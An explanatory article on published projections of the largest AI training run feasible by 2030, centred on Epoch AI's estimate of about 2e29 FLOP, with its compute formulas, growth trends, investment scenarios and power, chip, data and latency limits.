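# Published projections of the largest feasible AI training run by 2030

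## What a training-compute projection measures

A training run is the continuous computing job that produces one AI model. The developer's chips work through a large body of text, images or other data in batches. After each batch, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. A large run occupies thousands of chips for months. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Researchers write these large totals in shorthand, where 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

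Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Several research groups, forecasters and companies have since published estimates of how large a single training run could become by 2030. The best known is Epoch AI's August 2024 estimate of about 2e29 FLOP.

| Run | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-2 |
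|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2e21 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | 150 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2e25 | 10,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8e25 | 19,000 |
| Projected run | 2030 | 2e29 | 100,000,000 |

A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which itself used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Both ratios are uncertain because the GPT-4 figure rests on secondhand reports of OpenAI's hardware and schedule. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the group fills in its database, classes the GPT-4 figure as "speculative", meaning that the true value has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 31 either way. The projection of 2e29 FLOP does not depend on the GPT-4 estimate.

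Forecasters care about training compute because it roughly predicts how good a model will be. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as compute rises. In their fit, using 10,000 times the compute cuts the loss by about 37%. They expected the curve to flatten eventually, and a lower loss does not translate directly into skill at any given task. Still, forecasts of task performance can hold up across large increases in compute. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, used training runs of at most 1e22 FLOP, together with scores from older models, to predict how its 3.8e25 FLOP model would do on a test of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly low. That extrapolation is nearly as long as the one from GPT-4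 to 2e29 FLOP, though it covers only one multiple-choice test.

The EU AI Act also uses training compute, setting a threshold of 1e25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI points out that regulators with a fixed threshold must either cope with a growing number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would be 20,000 times the EU threshold.

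### Counting from the model and counting from the chips

If the developer has disclosed the size of the model and the amount of data, anyone can estimate the compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from a count of operations by Kaplan and colleagues. When the model processes a token (a word or a piece of a word) in the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The chips then work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, adding 4 FLOP, because for every layer the chips must calculate how the error depends on both the layer's parameters and its inputs.

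The formula leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another. These are a small share of the total unless the texts are long, and *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a recent measurement of about 2%. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the formula includes only the parameters active for each token.

The other method starts from the hardware:

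training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from their own memory or for results from other chips.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to compare the operation count with the hardware estimate. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the operation count is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8e25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each delivering about 400 trillion FLOP/s in the main configuration. At that speed, 16,384 chips would take 67 days. Epoch AI says the run took 72 days, and hardware failures and periods on fewer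 chips could easily account for the difference.

Epoch AI prefers the operation count for past models, since the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. Projections mostly have to use the hardware method, because nobody knows the size of a model that a developer will train in 2030, but there are published expansion plans for chip factories and power stations.

### A run of 2e29 FLOP, both ways

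A worked example in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis takes 16 million H100s, each with a peak of 2e15 FLOP/s, and runs them at 40% utilisation for six months, or about 15.8 million seconds:

16,000,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 15,800,000 ≈ 2e29 FLOP

A projection of training compute doesn't determine the size of the model, since a huge model trained on little data can use the same compute as a small model trained on a great deal. The usual way to choose the split is the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data to find the split that gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases, and tested this with Chinchilla,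 a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute.

With 20 tokens per parameter, the operation count is 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters), or 120 times the square of the parameter count. Setting this equal to 2e29 gives about 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens, which is 100 times the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B and 52 times its training data.

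These two numbers are much less reliable than the 2e29 FLOP they come from. The largest model for which Hoffmann and colleagues listed an optimal budget has 10 trillion parameters and needs 1.3e28 FLOP. The example uses about 15 times that compute, and they warned of significant uncertainty even within their table. They also fitted their data in three ways. The optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.50 or 0.49 in two of the fits, and 0.46 in the third. Small differences in the exponent matter over such a long extrapolation. Extending the third fit from its optimum at Gopher's budget to 2e29 FLOP gives roughly 14 trillion parameters and 2,400 trillion tokens. Meta's fit for Llama 3 gave an optimum of about 41 tokens per parameter at 3.8e25 FLOP, and extending it to 2e29 FLOP gives about 21 trillion parameters.

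Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter still held after they corrected ambiguities in the original parameter counts. But they refitted the same small runs, so their result supports the original analysis more than its extension to the larger runs projected for 2030.

Developers also depart from the rule on purpose. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so if a model will serve many users, it can be worth training a smaller one on far more tokens than the rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

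The ratio of training tokens to parameters matters a good deal for projections that start from the supply of data. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a given stock of tokens supports a run of 0.3 × tokens² FLOP. If the best ratio is 40, the same stock supports a run half as large. The ratio doesn't affect projections that count chips or electricity, because the hardware formula contains neither parameters nor tokens.

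### H100-equivalents, precision and utilisation

Developers use many kinds of chip, so projections convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing power. Under the current definition, which Epoch AI uses for its chip sales data, computing power means peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at this, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The single training run in the example above would have required about all of that capacity for half a year.

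Precision, the number of bits that store each number, often causes confusion. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers (the FP16 format) and about 2e15 on 8-bit numbers (FP8). The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists twice these values, with a note that the listed values assume sparsity, a shortcut for calculations with many zeros. Using the listed values in the formula doubles the result.

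The usual count of training compute does not adjust for numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation each count as one FLOP. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* notes this about the Epoch AI figures it republishes. The 16 million chips would therefore produce 2e29 FLOP in six months of training at 8 bits, or 1e29 at 16 bits. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. Epoch AI expects frontier developers to have switched to 8 bits by 2030, and the 2e29 figure depends on that switch.

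The choice of precision can also change a count of chips. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI defined H100-equivalents at 16 bits and gave the example of a cluster of 100,000 Amazon Trainium2 chips with a peak of 65e18 FLOP/s. The cluster equals 66,000 H100s if that peak is for 16-bit numbers and 33,000 if it is for 8-bit numbers.

The example also assumes 40% utilisation, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, cites published figures of 46% for Google's PaLM and 38–43% for Llama 3. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists only 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. At 21%, the 16 million H100s would deliver 1.1e29 FLOP instead of 2e29, or about 5e28 if they also ran at 16-bit precision. Utilisation also tends to fall as clusters grow. Meta's fell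 from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, which is a thousandth of the number in the example.

### What belongs to the run

Developers train a language model in two main stages: pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and post-training, in which the developer tunes it to follow instructions and improves particular skills. Our World in Data describes its compute figures as the sum of pre-training and fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, but the underlying Epoch AI database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, according to its guide. The discrepancy hardly mattered when post-training added little to the total compute.

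Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, makes the boundary harder to draw because generating the attempts can take more compute than learning from them. DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute on simulated games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as on training the underlying model. The training total also excludes inference, which is running a finished model, yet Epoch AI estimates that letting a model reason step by step, with ten times the inference compute, can improve its output as much as ten times the training compute. Two models with equally large training runs may therefore differ widely in capability and in the total compute their developers used.

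### Feasible, on-trend and expected runs

"Training runs could reach 2e29 FLOP by 2030" may mean that there will be enough chips, power and data for one developer to do a run of that size, or that past growth leads to that size if it continues. A reader may also take it as a forecast that some company will carry out such a run. These three readings are easy to confuse because two of them happen to give the same number.

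Epoch AI's figure of 2e29 FLOP is an estimate of the largest training run that projected supplies would allow by 2030. Extrapolating past growth is a separate calculation. The largest runs by mid-2024 had used about 5e25 FLOP, and six more years of fourfold annual growth would give 5e25 × 4⁶, which is also about 2e29 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth, which is also within Epoch AI's estimate of the past rate, would give about 8e29 FLOP.

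An extrapolation can also miss limits on a trend. Epoch AI split past growth into the factors of the hardware formula and found that each year chips had become about 1.4 times faster, runs had used 1.7 times as many chips, and runs had lasted 1.5 times as long. If run length kept growing at that rate for six more years, Llama's 72 days would become about two and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks developers are unlikely to let a run last more than one year.

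A projection of the largest feasible run doesn't predict whether anyone will pay for it. Epoch AI estimated that the chips for a 2e29 FLOP run would cost around $200 billion and called it at least plausible that companies would invest on that scale, but left the question outside its analysis. The feasible figure still depends on some guesses about behaviour. Developers divide their computing power among research, training and inference, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes, and they compete for chips, so an estimate of the largest run must assume how much of the world's supply one company can gather and how much of that it will commit to a single run. Epoch AI's central assumption in 2024 was 26% of all AI chips.

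Different evidence would count against a forecast of the largest training run and an estimate of the largest feasible one. If the largest run of 2030 turns out to be 1e28 FLOP, a trend-based forecast of 2e29 would be wrong, but the estimate of what was feasible could still be right, since developers may have had the chips and used them for something else. Refuting that estimate would require showing that the necessary supplies fell short or finding a run well above the estimated maximum.

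## Projections that extend past growth

The simplest way to project training compute is to plot past runs by date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. On that scale a straight line means growth by the same factor every year. To extend it, a forecaster takes the compute of a recent run and multiplies by the growth factor once for each year ahead. A footnote to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the August 2024 analysis behind the 2e29 figure, gives the whole calculation, starting from Llama 3.1 405B:

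3.8e25 × 4.1⁶ ≈ 1.8e29 FLOP

Epoch AI rounds this to 2e29. Meta released the model in July 2024, so six years of growth end in mid-2030. At this pace, counting to the end of 2030 would nearly double the result, and counting only to the start of the year would more than halve it.

The growth factor matters more, because the calculation raises it to the sixth power. From the same start:

3.8e25 × 3⁶ ≈ 2.8e28 FLOP

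3.8e25 × 4⁶ ≈ 1.6e29 FLOP

3.8e25 × 5⁶ ≈ 5.9e29 FLOP

The run at fivefold growth is 21 times as large as the run at threefold growth.

### The growth rate and its uncertainty

Epoch AI estimated the factor of 4.1 in May 2024 by fitting a trend to "notable" models released since 2010. A model counts as notable if it has a paper with more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognised benchmark, is historically important or is widely used. Many small academic models qualify, so Epoch AI looked separately at frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. The table extends each fitted rate, including two from later updates, over the same six years, starting from Llama 3.1 405B.

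| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Result for mid-2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 1.8e29 |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 8.4e29 |
| Frontier models, without two Go programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 2.1e29 |
| Frontier models, with the Go programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 4.9e28 |
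| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 5.9e29 |
| Notable models, later update | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× (4.3–5.2) | 4.1e29 |
| Frontier language models, later update | since 2020 | 5× (4–6) | 5.9e29 |

Epoch AI's later update on notable models fitted a trend line to 428 models. The line accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of their compute, which is unsurprising because the data include both small academic models and the largest commercial ones. A fit to frontier models alone, in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, gives growth of 4.8× a year and accounts for 91% of the variation. The fivefold rate for language models appears in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026.

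The intervals cover only uncertainty about the slope of the past trend, not about whether the trend will continue. Even so, they become wide after six years. The interval for notable models in the 2024 fit gives a range of 1e29 to 3.6e29 FLOP. For the ten largest language models, the range is 3e28 to 6e30 FLOP, a factor of about 170.

Including DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, cuts the projection for 2030 to about a quarter of what it is without them. Both used far more training compute than other models of their time, mostly for simulated games, so growth after 2018 starts from a high point and looks slower. Epoch AI left them out as untypical of modern machine learning. In its later data, AlphaGo Zero has only 6.5e20 FLOP, a third of GPT-2's figure, presumably because the count no longer includes the simulated games.

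Epoch AI also checked its 2024 growth rates by projecting from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Growth of 4× a year gives 4e25 FLOP and 5× gives 8e25, compared with an estimated 5e25 for the actual run. This is only a limited test because the rates were estimated from data that included Gemini Ultra. Using only models released up to mid-2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Projected over the three and a half years from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, the slower rate gives a figure almost three times too low and the faster rate one more than five times too high.

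### A thousandfold increase by 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, applies the same method to compute and the other inputs of AI development. It concludes that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, or about 1e29 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth over five years gives a factor of 1,024. A thousandfold increase to 1e29 FLOP implies that the largest run of 2025 used 1e26 FLOP, but Epoch AI's own data put xAI's Grok 3 at 3.5e26 in February of that year and Grok 4 at 5e26 in July. A thousand times Grok 4's compute would be 5e29 FLOP, so 1e29 is best read as an order of magnitude.

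The cluster for such a run would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP, and draw roughly 10 GW. A single model would cost much less, in the billions, because the developer would keep using the chips for other work.

Epoch AI defends extrapolation as a baseline, which means examining recent growth and its causes, then assuming that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it can't. The growth of training compute has lasted for more than 14 years, through changes as large as the arrival of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Epoch AI argues that orders for the next generation of clusters already support the trend until 2028.

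Epoch AI also discusses what could break the trend. Investors could lose confidence, governments could regulate AI tightly, and chips or electricity could run short. AI could also take over a substantial part of AI research, which might raise or lower the amount of compute developers need. Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty, because the other obstacles look surmountable to anyone willing to pay.

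The argument that investors will pay is partly an extrapolation. Revenue at the leading AI companies had grown about threefold a year for a couple of years, and growth at that rate would bring in hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. But that revenue depends on better models, which in Epoch AI's account depend on more compute, which depends on investment. Investment depends in turn on revenue, so a disappointment in any of these could slow the others.

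### Extending the growth of supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) base their projection in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* on supercomputers rather than models. They collected data on about 500 systems that came into use between 2019 and early 2025. They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it was on a single campus, contained AI chips and was at least 1% as fast as the leading system at the time. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked among the ten fastest when they first ran.

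| | Growth per year (90% interval) | Leading system, March 2025 | Extended to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 2.5× (2.4–2.7) | 2e20 FLOP/s | 2e22 FLOP/s |
| Number of chips | 1.6× (1.5–1.8) | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× (1.8–2.1) | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0× (1.6–2.2) | 300 MW | 9 GW |

The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. Company-owned systems grew faster than the rest, at 2.7× a year. At that rate, the leading system in 2030 would run at nearly 4e22 FLOP/s.

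If a developer ran the projected machine for six months at 40% utilisation, the training run would total 1.3e29 FLOP at 16-bit precision, or about 2.5e29 if the chips were twice as fast at 8 bits. Both figures are close to Epoch AI's 2e29. But developers have rarely used all of a machine of this rank for one run. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned system was consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training run required. If that gap persisted, the 2030 run would be about 1.3e28 FLOP at 16 bits or 2.5e28 at 8 bits.

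A projection based on the largest single machine can also be too low, because a developer can connect several campuses and train on all of them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5.

The supercomputer data help explain why training compute has grown faster than supercomputer speed. The speed of the fastest company-owned systems grew about 3.0× a year, measuring each at the precision where it is fastest, and the length of the largest training runs grew 1.4× a year. Multiplied together, these give 4.2× a year, the same as Epoch AI's rate for frontier models after 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, supercomputer speed would have to grow faster to keep training compute on its trend.

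### Three scenarios for investment

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) replaces the single line with three scenarios. Its main purpose is to count models, but it first projects the largest run by multiplying the money spent on the cluster by the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then uses the pattern of past releases to estimate how far each year's other models fall below the largest one.

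In the median scenario, training compute keeps growing at 4.6× a year, and the largest cluster in 2030 costs $200 billion. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints within two years. Developers finish the clusters already under construction, and investment in the largest cluster then levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation, so spending on the largest cluster reaches $1 trillion.

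| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | First model above 1e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 | 2027 |

The scenarios share the same assumptions about chip prices and run length, so the size of the largest run varies with the cost of the cluster. The largest run in the conservative scenario is about a seventh the size of the median scenario's, and the largest in the aggressive scenario is five times the median's. The model counts also depend on how many notable models developers publish each year and how many of those come within a factor of ten of the largest run, and both assumptions differ by scenario. The counts are therefore a poor guide to the size of the largest run, because there could be hundreds of models above 1e26 FLOP whether or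 not any run reaches 2e29 FLOP.

Epoch AI originally projected $300 billion in its median scenario and $2 trillion in its aggressive one. It lowered both figures after calculating that the projected models would together need an unreasonably large amount of electricity. The revised scenarios are therefore not based on extrapolation alone.

A figure of $200 billion appears in all three projections, but they share much of their evidence, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* has four authors, three of whom list Epoch AI as an affiliation, and all three projections use Epoch AI's data on models and hardware.

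### Where the trend can break

Extrapolation assumes that the causes of past growth will continue to produce growth at the same rate. Growth in frontier training compute has already slowed once. When Epoch AI resampled its data 1,000 times, a line with a bend fitted the frontier models better than a straight line every time, with the bend most likely around 2018. Its tentative explanation is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly with modest clusters until about 1e22 FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Language model compute grew about 9.5× a year overall from 2017 to 2024, but growth among the largest language models also slowed, to about 5× a year around 2020, once they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds.

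In both cases a temporary source of growth ran out, and a trend line fitted beforehand would have overestimated later growth. Training runs may also stop getting longer soon, perhaps around 2027 by Epoch AI's estimate, which would end one source of current growth. Epoch AI recommends its growth rate of 4–5× a year only as a starting point, before a forecaster considers bottlenecks or speed-ups.

The method also has no upper limit. If the growth that Pilz and colleagues measured continued for five more years, the cost of the leading machine would rise from $200 billion in 2030 to about $5 trillion in 2035, roughly a sixth of current US GDP. The world's supply of AI computing capacity could limit growth sooner. According to *AI in 2030*, a frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity worldwide in 2025, and that capacity was growing 2.3× a year. If runs stay the same length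 and their compute grows fourfold a year, a single run would need about 40% of the world's capacity after five years. If their compute grows fivefold a year, it would need about 120%.

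## How Epoch AI's 2024 model combines four limits

The trend line gives 2e29 FLOP for 2030, but it doesn't account for whether the world can supply the chips and electricity for such a run. In an August 2024 analysis, Epoch AI director Jaime Sevilla and his colleagues examined whether it was technically feasible for training compute to keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. That is faster than the peak growth of mobile phone adoption, which doubled each year, and of human genome sequencing, which grew 3.3-fold a year.

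Epoch AI examined four possible limits on training runs: the electricity available to data centres, the number of AI chips that manufacturers can produce, the stock of training data, and a speed limit it calls the latency wall. A model's layers have to be processed one after another, and so do the batches of training data, so extra chips can't shorten a run below a minimum length. For each one, Epoch AI estimated the largest run possible in 2030 if that were the only limit.

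The chip and data estimates are global, but the power estimate covers only the United States. Epoch AI acknowledged that developers might prefer other countries, since Chinese providers had installed over a terawatt of power capacity in a decade.

Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* describes the analysis as a study of compute for pre-training, and the simulation does not separately account for reinforcement learning. The focus on pre-training matters little for power and chips, which limit any kind of computation. It affects the data and latency estimates more, because they assume the pre-training rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

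### Willingness to invest

Epoch AI's analysis did not cover whether anyone would pay for such a run, but it briefly gave reasons why someone might. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace much of their labour would justify investments in the trillions. Epoch AI also suggested developments that might persuade investors along the way, such as a model like GPT-5 bringing in over $20 billion within a year of its release.

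In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety researchers called Epoch AI's analysis the most detailed study of the topic to date. They also noted that it provides no evidence that developers will be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. They think this will largely depend on whether intermediate models keep improving enough to be worth a great deal of money.

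The simulation does account for investment indirectly. The power estimate uses growth forecasts from utilities and analysts, and the chip estimate uses manufacturers' expansion plans. Utilities and manufacturers expand when they expect customers to pay, so their plans reflect expected demand. The results are therefore closer to the largest run that expected supply would allow than to a physical maximum. Epoch AI also considered what would happen if TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, used all its most advanced production lines for AI. One developer could then reach 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP, several times the main chip estimate.

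### From guesses to a simulation

Many inputs are uncertain, such as how fast chip production will grow or how long developers will let a run continue, so Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, a computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs affects the projection.

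For each input, the researchers chose 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles: a value they thought had a 10% chance of being too high, a middle value, and one with a 10% chance of being too low. Epoch AI says it based these choices on the evidence it could find and its own guesses and intuitions. The software then fitted a metalog distribution to the three values. The metalog is a flexible family of probability curves that can match chosen percentiles even when they are lopsided, such as when a quantity could be far above the middle value but only slightly below it. The team also ruled out impossible values by keeping percentages between 0 and 100 and growth rates at or above zero.

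For example, the model uses an 80% interval of two to nine months for run length, with a 10% chance of a shorter run and a 10% chance of a longer one. The power and chip limits are both proportional to run length, so they are 4.5 times as high for a nine-month run as for a two-month run.

The main argument against longer runs is that chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an interview Filan conducted while the analysis was still under way, Sevilla compared this to the sequencing of human DNA, where a later project with better technology finished before an earlier one. He also thought that keeping a single run going for more than a year would be technically very difficult.

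### Correlated inputs

Drawing each input independently would produce some implausible combinations, such as a boom in chip production with almost no new data centres to house the chips. The team used a Gaussian copula to avoid this. In each repetition, the computer draws correlated numbers from bell curves, converts each number to a percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the input's own metalog distribution. This makes the inputs tend to move together while preserving their individual distributions.

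Epoch AI lists nine correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. Growth in US data centre power and growth in chip production have a correlation of 0.5, because large investments in chips would probably bring investments in power. The stocks of text and image data have a correlation of 0.7, since an internet with more of one probably has more of the other. Run length has a correlation of −0.7 with how fast chips improve. If chips improve slowly, developers gain less by waiting and may as well train for longer.

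Two of the nine correlations don't match their explanations. Run length has a correlation of 0.5 with both growth in data centre power and growth in chip production. The stated reason is that developers will train for longer to get around a shortage. But a shortage means slow growth, so this reasoning implies negative correlations. With positive ones, slow growth tends to coincide with short runs, and both reduce the result.

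The signs may be misprints. If they aren't, the published intervals for power and chips are too wide, although their centers would hardly change. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the power available to a distributed run is 2 to 45 GW. As a rough illustration, if this power itself, rather than only its growth, were correlated with run length, the 80% interval for power multiplied by run length would have a top about 60 times its bottom at a correlation of 0.5, but only about 15 times at −0.5.

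### Combining power and bandwidth

The simulation estimates three of the four limits with one series of calculations each. For chips, it adds up several years of production, accounts for chips getting faster each year, and takes the fraction that one developer can commit to a run. For data, it estimates the usable stock of text, images and video and applies the 20-token rule. For latency, it solves a set of equations linking the size of the AI model being trained to the delays between chips.

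The power limit is more complicated because a developer can train on one large campus or spread the run over many sites. Using many sites gives access to more electricity, but the connections between them must also have enough bandwidth to carry the model's updates. The simulation calculates the run that each factor allows and combines them as follows:

power limit = max(single-campus run, min(run allowed by distributed power, run allowed by bandwidth))

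The inner part takes the smaller of two numbers because a distributed run needs both electricity and bandwidth. The outer part takes the larger because the developer can choose the better arrangement. Suppose that in one draw the distributed sites have power for 8e29 FLOP and bandwidth for 5e29, while the best campus could support 1e29. The limit is then 5e29. If in another draw the distributed sites have power for only 3e28 FLOP and the best campus could support 2e29, the developer uses the campus and the limit is 2e29.

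Bandwidth seldom matters much because the 80% interval for that limit, 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, is mostly above what the power supply allows. Including the single-campus option, at 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, doesn't change the final interval after rounding either. The result is mainly an estimate of how much electricity one company could obtain from across the United States.

### The four results

The table gives the 80% intervals for 2030. The geometric middle is the point halfway between the two ends on a logarithmic scale.

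| Limit | 80% interval (FLOP) | Geometric middle (FLOP) | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | 2e29 | 100 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 (median 9e29) | 7e29 | 50 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3e30 | 3,300 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 2e31 | 33 |

Epoch AI concludes that power is likely to limit training runs first, followed by chips. It calls data the most uncertain limit and latency a distant one. It also thinks power may be easier to expand than chip production. The energy industry is less concentrated, and suppliers have added around 100 GW before, so they should be able to do it again with three to five years' notice. Chip manufacturers already devote most of their advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, to data centre chips, and new factories need enormous investments and specialised workers.

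The ranking uses the middle of each interval, but the order is different at the lower ends. At the 10th percentile, data allows only 6e28 FLOP and chips allow 1e29. Data is therefore at least as likely as chips to limit a run to well below 2e29 FLOP, even though its middle estimate is several times higher.

Estimates of the chip limit can also depend heavily on the method. In the interview with Filan, Sevilla roughly estimated that a run using the world's entire output of AI chips would reach 1e30 FLOP. In the finished simulation, a single developer could reach nearly that much with only about a quarter of the supply.

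### How likely is "likely feasible"?

In the same article, Epoch AI says that a run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 is "likely feasible", is "very likely possible" and "will be feasible", which are quite different levels of confidence. The wording in the *2024 Impact Report* is "quite likely", under "fairly conservative assumptions".

Epoch AI took the figure of 2e29 FLOP from the trend and compared it with the four limits. The figure is well below the middle of the chip, data and latency intervals, but exactly at the geometric middle of the power interval. If the simulated results are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, about half of them leave too little power for a run of that size. The run is feasible only if all four limits allow it, so the chance that it is feasible is at most about 50%.

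The text of the article gives no probability that all four limits allow the run together, and no combined interval. To find them, one would record the smallest of the four limits in every draw of the simulation. The published intervals are enough for a rough estimate, however. Suppose each limit follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to its interval. Power then allows 2e29 FLOP in 50% of cases, chips and data in about 80% each, and latency in nearly all. If the limits were independent, the chance that all four allow it would be:

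0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 ≈ 0.32

The power and chip limits aren't independent. Power and chips tend to grow together in the simulation, and both limits depend on run length and on one developer's share of the supply. When one limit is high, the other usually is too, which raises the joint probability. If their correlation is 0.5, the joint probability is about 37%. Taken at face value, the intervals support a probability between a third and a half, which is lower than "likely" usually means.

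The same calculation gives a 50% probability that the four limits would allow a training run of about 1e29 FLOP. That is half the headline figure, but the difference is only six months of progress if training compute grows fourfold a year. The headline figure is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it is stated with too much confidence. The probability rises to nearly 80% for a run of about 3e28 FLOP, or 1,500 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

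### Are the estimates conservative?

The probability should be higher if the intervals are too low, and Epoch AI gives several reasons to think they are. It assumed that US power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast, although a developer willing to pay for new power stations could obtain much more. It excluded synthetic data, which is training data generated by AI models. It also assumed developers would not train with 4-bit numbers, a method researchers had demonstrated but not shown to be useful in practice.

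Of these choices, faster growth in power would help most, because power is the main obstacle. Even an unlimited supply of synthetic data would leave the overall probability at 50% or less, because data isn't the tightest limit. If 4-bit training doubled a chip's speed for the same electricity, as the move from 16 to 8 bits does, the middle of the power interval would rise to 4e29 FLOP and the rough joint probability to about a half.

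Other choices were optimistic. The data estimate ignored mixture-of-experts models, although Epoch AI noted that developers of these models could run out of data at a tenth of the compute or less. Dividing the data interval by ten would lower the chance of having enough data for a 2e29 FLOP run from about 80% to under 60%. Epoch AI also suspected that its estimate of the latency limit was too high. It left out the memory wall, where chips sit idle because they can't fetch numbers from memory fast enough, though it expected this to be a tighter limit than latency on current hardware. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) puts the end of efficient scaling on H100s at about 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of the headline figure, though faster connections and memory would raise it.

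The power estimate is conservative, which could change the conclusion, while the data and latency estimates could be too high or too low. The case for calling a 2e29 FLOP run "likely" depends mostly on whether the United States can add power faster than its utilities expected in 2024.

### How others have repeated the result

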